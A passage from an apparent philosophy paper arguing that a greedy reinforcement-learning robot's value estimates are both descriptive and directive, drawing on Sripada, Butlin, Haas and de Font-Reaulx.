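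That seems right about reward, but less so about value. Once the reward signal is fixed, an estimate of future reward can be wrong, and temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects it even if the error doesn't affect the robot's choices. So we can judge the robot's choices by reward and still judge its value estimates by accuracy.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says that an agent's direction comes from its reward function, which assigns a reward to each outcome. He calls it the agent's "North Star". A designer or biology has to specify it in advance. Suppose an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes. Sripada argues that if the agent's values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose actions that lead to cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because it uses the reward function to measure success when it learns.

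Sripada considers the reply that experience might correct a bad reward function, as evidence corrects a person's initial beliefs. He answers that beliefs correspond to learned values, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

This is a good account of why reward matters more than other signals to an ordinary agent, but it doesn't make direction independent of use. A program could learn accurate values for the same cheese and grapes and only log them, or always pick the option with the lowest value. Sripada could answer that cheese then isn't really that system's reward, since an agent's reward is whatever its actions are optimised to increase. That would be sensible, but it defines reward by its role in selecting behaviour, and merely labelling an input channel "reward" wouldn't direct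 any action.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes a related case for the importance of training. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of a system's outputs, meaning what they help to bring about. Applied to GVFs, this distinguishes the robot's actions from its estimates. Training favours actions that lead to more reward, but a TD update only makes an estimate more accurate, regardless of what the estimate brings about. So even in an ordinary agent, sensitivity to consequences is a property of the values and chooser together, not of how each value is learned.

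### Valuation as a basic part of minds

Some philosophers think evaluating is one of the most basic things minds do, which might suggest that values are directive by nature. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues that minds continually assess things as better or worse, in addition to forming beliefs about them. She calls this valuation.

Her evidence comes from many kinds of mental activity. When a person's two eyes receive different images, the person sees them alternately, and the one associated with a reward tends to dominate. People remember to carry out a task more reliably if they expect money for it. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, often have trouble with this kind of memory.

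Haas defends only the claim that valuation is widespread. She compares it to saying that lots of swans are white, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. She doesn't endorse the stronger claims that valuation guides all mental selection or that thinking depends on it.

Haas's view fits the argument from GVFs better than it might seem to. She holds that the function of valuation, which she takes to be basic to minds, is to guide selection, such as what to notice, remember or do. A prediction of light that never helps to select anything would therefore not perform this function, even if it had the same equation as a value that did. Her evidence shows that reward affects many kinds of selection, but it doesn't establish that every value-like quantity in a brain is directive.

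Sripada's position is similar. de Font-Reaulx (2026) summarises it in *Evidentialism about Reward* as the view that minds have simple representations that track expected value and steer behaviour, so steering is part of the description. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada considers the related idea that value is a single currency in which the mind compares its options. Critics object that some pathways to action bypass value and that different psychological systems don't share a currency. The mice that seemed to form habits from errors in predicting their own actions may be an example of such a bypass.

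Hayden and Niv consider a more radical possibility, that the brain doesn't represent economic value, meaning a single numerical scale for everything. Many neurons' activity varies with how much an animal values an option, but as with probes of trained networks, this doesn't show that the neurons' purpose is to encode value. An animal could also choose well just by ranking its options. If Hayden and Niv's alternative is correct, it is a serious problem for Sripada's view of human minds, and perhaps for Haas's. It wouldn't affect the argument from GVFs, because an engineer can find a robot's values in its memory and read the program that uses them.

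### Correcting a value while acting on it

A greedy robot chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, and TD errors change those values as it acts. This might suggest that the values are only descriptions, because we don't correct a directive, such as a shopping list, to match what the shopper bought.

De Font-Reaulx offers one account of how values can both be corrected by evidence and direct action. In standard reinforcement learning, he notes, reward both updates the agent's values and is what the agent is trying to get. He argues that in people and other animals, different things play these two roles. On his view, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, much as the light reaching the eye is evidence about an object's distance. The mind's value representations estimate basic value and also regulate motivation.

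On this view, TD learning can still find the right values if the reward signal is correct on average, but it won't if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

He also argues that his view explains why somebody who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though no reward signal has arrived. This is weaker support, because an agent that plans with a model could also come to want the donut less by predicting less future reward. But the view does show that a value can, without contradiction, both be corrected by evidence and move an agent to act.

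The greedy robot illustrates this without any assumption about basic value, because whether its estimates are accurate is separate from whether it follows them. Suppose it predicts 10 units of light for turning left and 2 for turning right. If it turns left and receives less light than it predicted, the estimate was wrong and TD learning lowers it, but the robot did what its values directed. Now suppose that a fault in the greedy program makes the robot turn right, where it receives exactly the 2 units it predicted. The estimates are accurate, but the robot has not done what they directed, so the remedy is to repair the program.

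The greedy program follows the same rule, choosing the action with the highest value, in a robot that seeks light and in one that delivers parcels. When the first robot acts, only its values make it seek light. This is a problem for the view that the values are just beliefs about how much light each action brings and that the program supplies all the direction. In an agent with separate goal weights, the weights make it seek light, so the predictions can be purely descriptive.

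This is a good reason to treat a greedy agent's values as both descriptive and directive, provided that "directive" applies to the values as part of the agent and not to the numbers alone. The robot with the film can have the same values and do the opposite. A robot's choices depend on the signal its values predict, but its program determines whether it seeks or avoids that signal.
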